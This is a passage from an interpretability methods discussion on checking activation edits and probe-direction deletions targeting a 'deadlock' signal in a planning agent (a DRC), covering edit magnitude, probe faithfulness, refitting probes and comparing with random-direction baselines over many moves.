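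Holding value fixed increases this risk. If p and u point in similar directions, little of p is left in q, so the edit has to be larger. If their cosine similarity is 0.9, the edit is 2.3 times as large as one that lets value change, and at 0.99 it is 7.1 times as large. The researcher should measure how far the edited activations are from natural ones and discard edits that move them well outside the normal range.

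A failed edit can also mislead. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) describes probes that put large weight on directions with almost no effect on the network's output. An edit along such a probe's weights might do nothing even if the network used a deadlock signal in a slightly different direction. By the paper's definition, a probe is faithful only if the output shifts in the way expected from the edited property, so an edit that merely makes the agent hesitate doesn't show that the probe is faithful.

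Removing one direction may also leave the information in place. *Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends training a new probe after each removal and deleting all the directions from which probes can still decode the property. The damage should then be compared with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, the full deletion reduced relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, while the random deletions reduced it by less than 0.03. Probes also worked best several blocks above the layer where deletion did the most damage, so a deadlock edit should not be limited to the layer with the best probe.

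In a DRC, deleted information can return within one tick because every layer receives the encoded board again, so the researcher would have to repeat the deletion at every tick, as Bush and colleagues did with their edits on Cutoff levels.

Finally, an edit may affect only the next move. Taufeeque and colleagues scored edits by whether the agent's action changed, and their agent usually went back to a better plan when the edits ended. A deadlock edit should change the planned routes at squares the researcher didn't touch, and change play over perhaps 20 moves. The network receives the real board throughout, so we would expect play to return to normal after the edits end even if the signal were genuine. The comparison with random directions therefore has to cover moves both during and after the edits.
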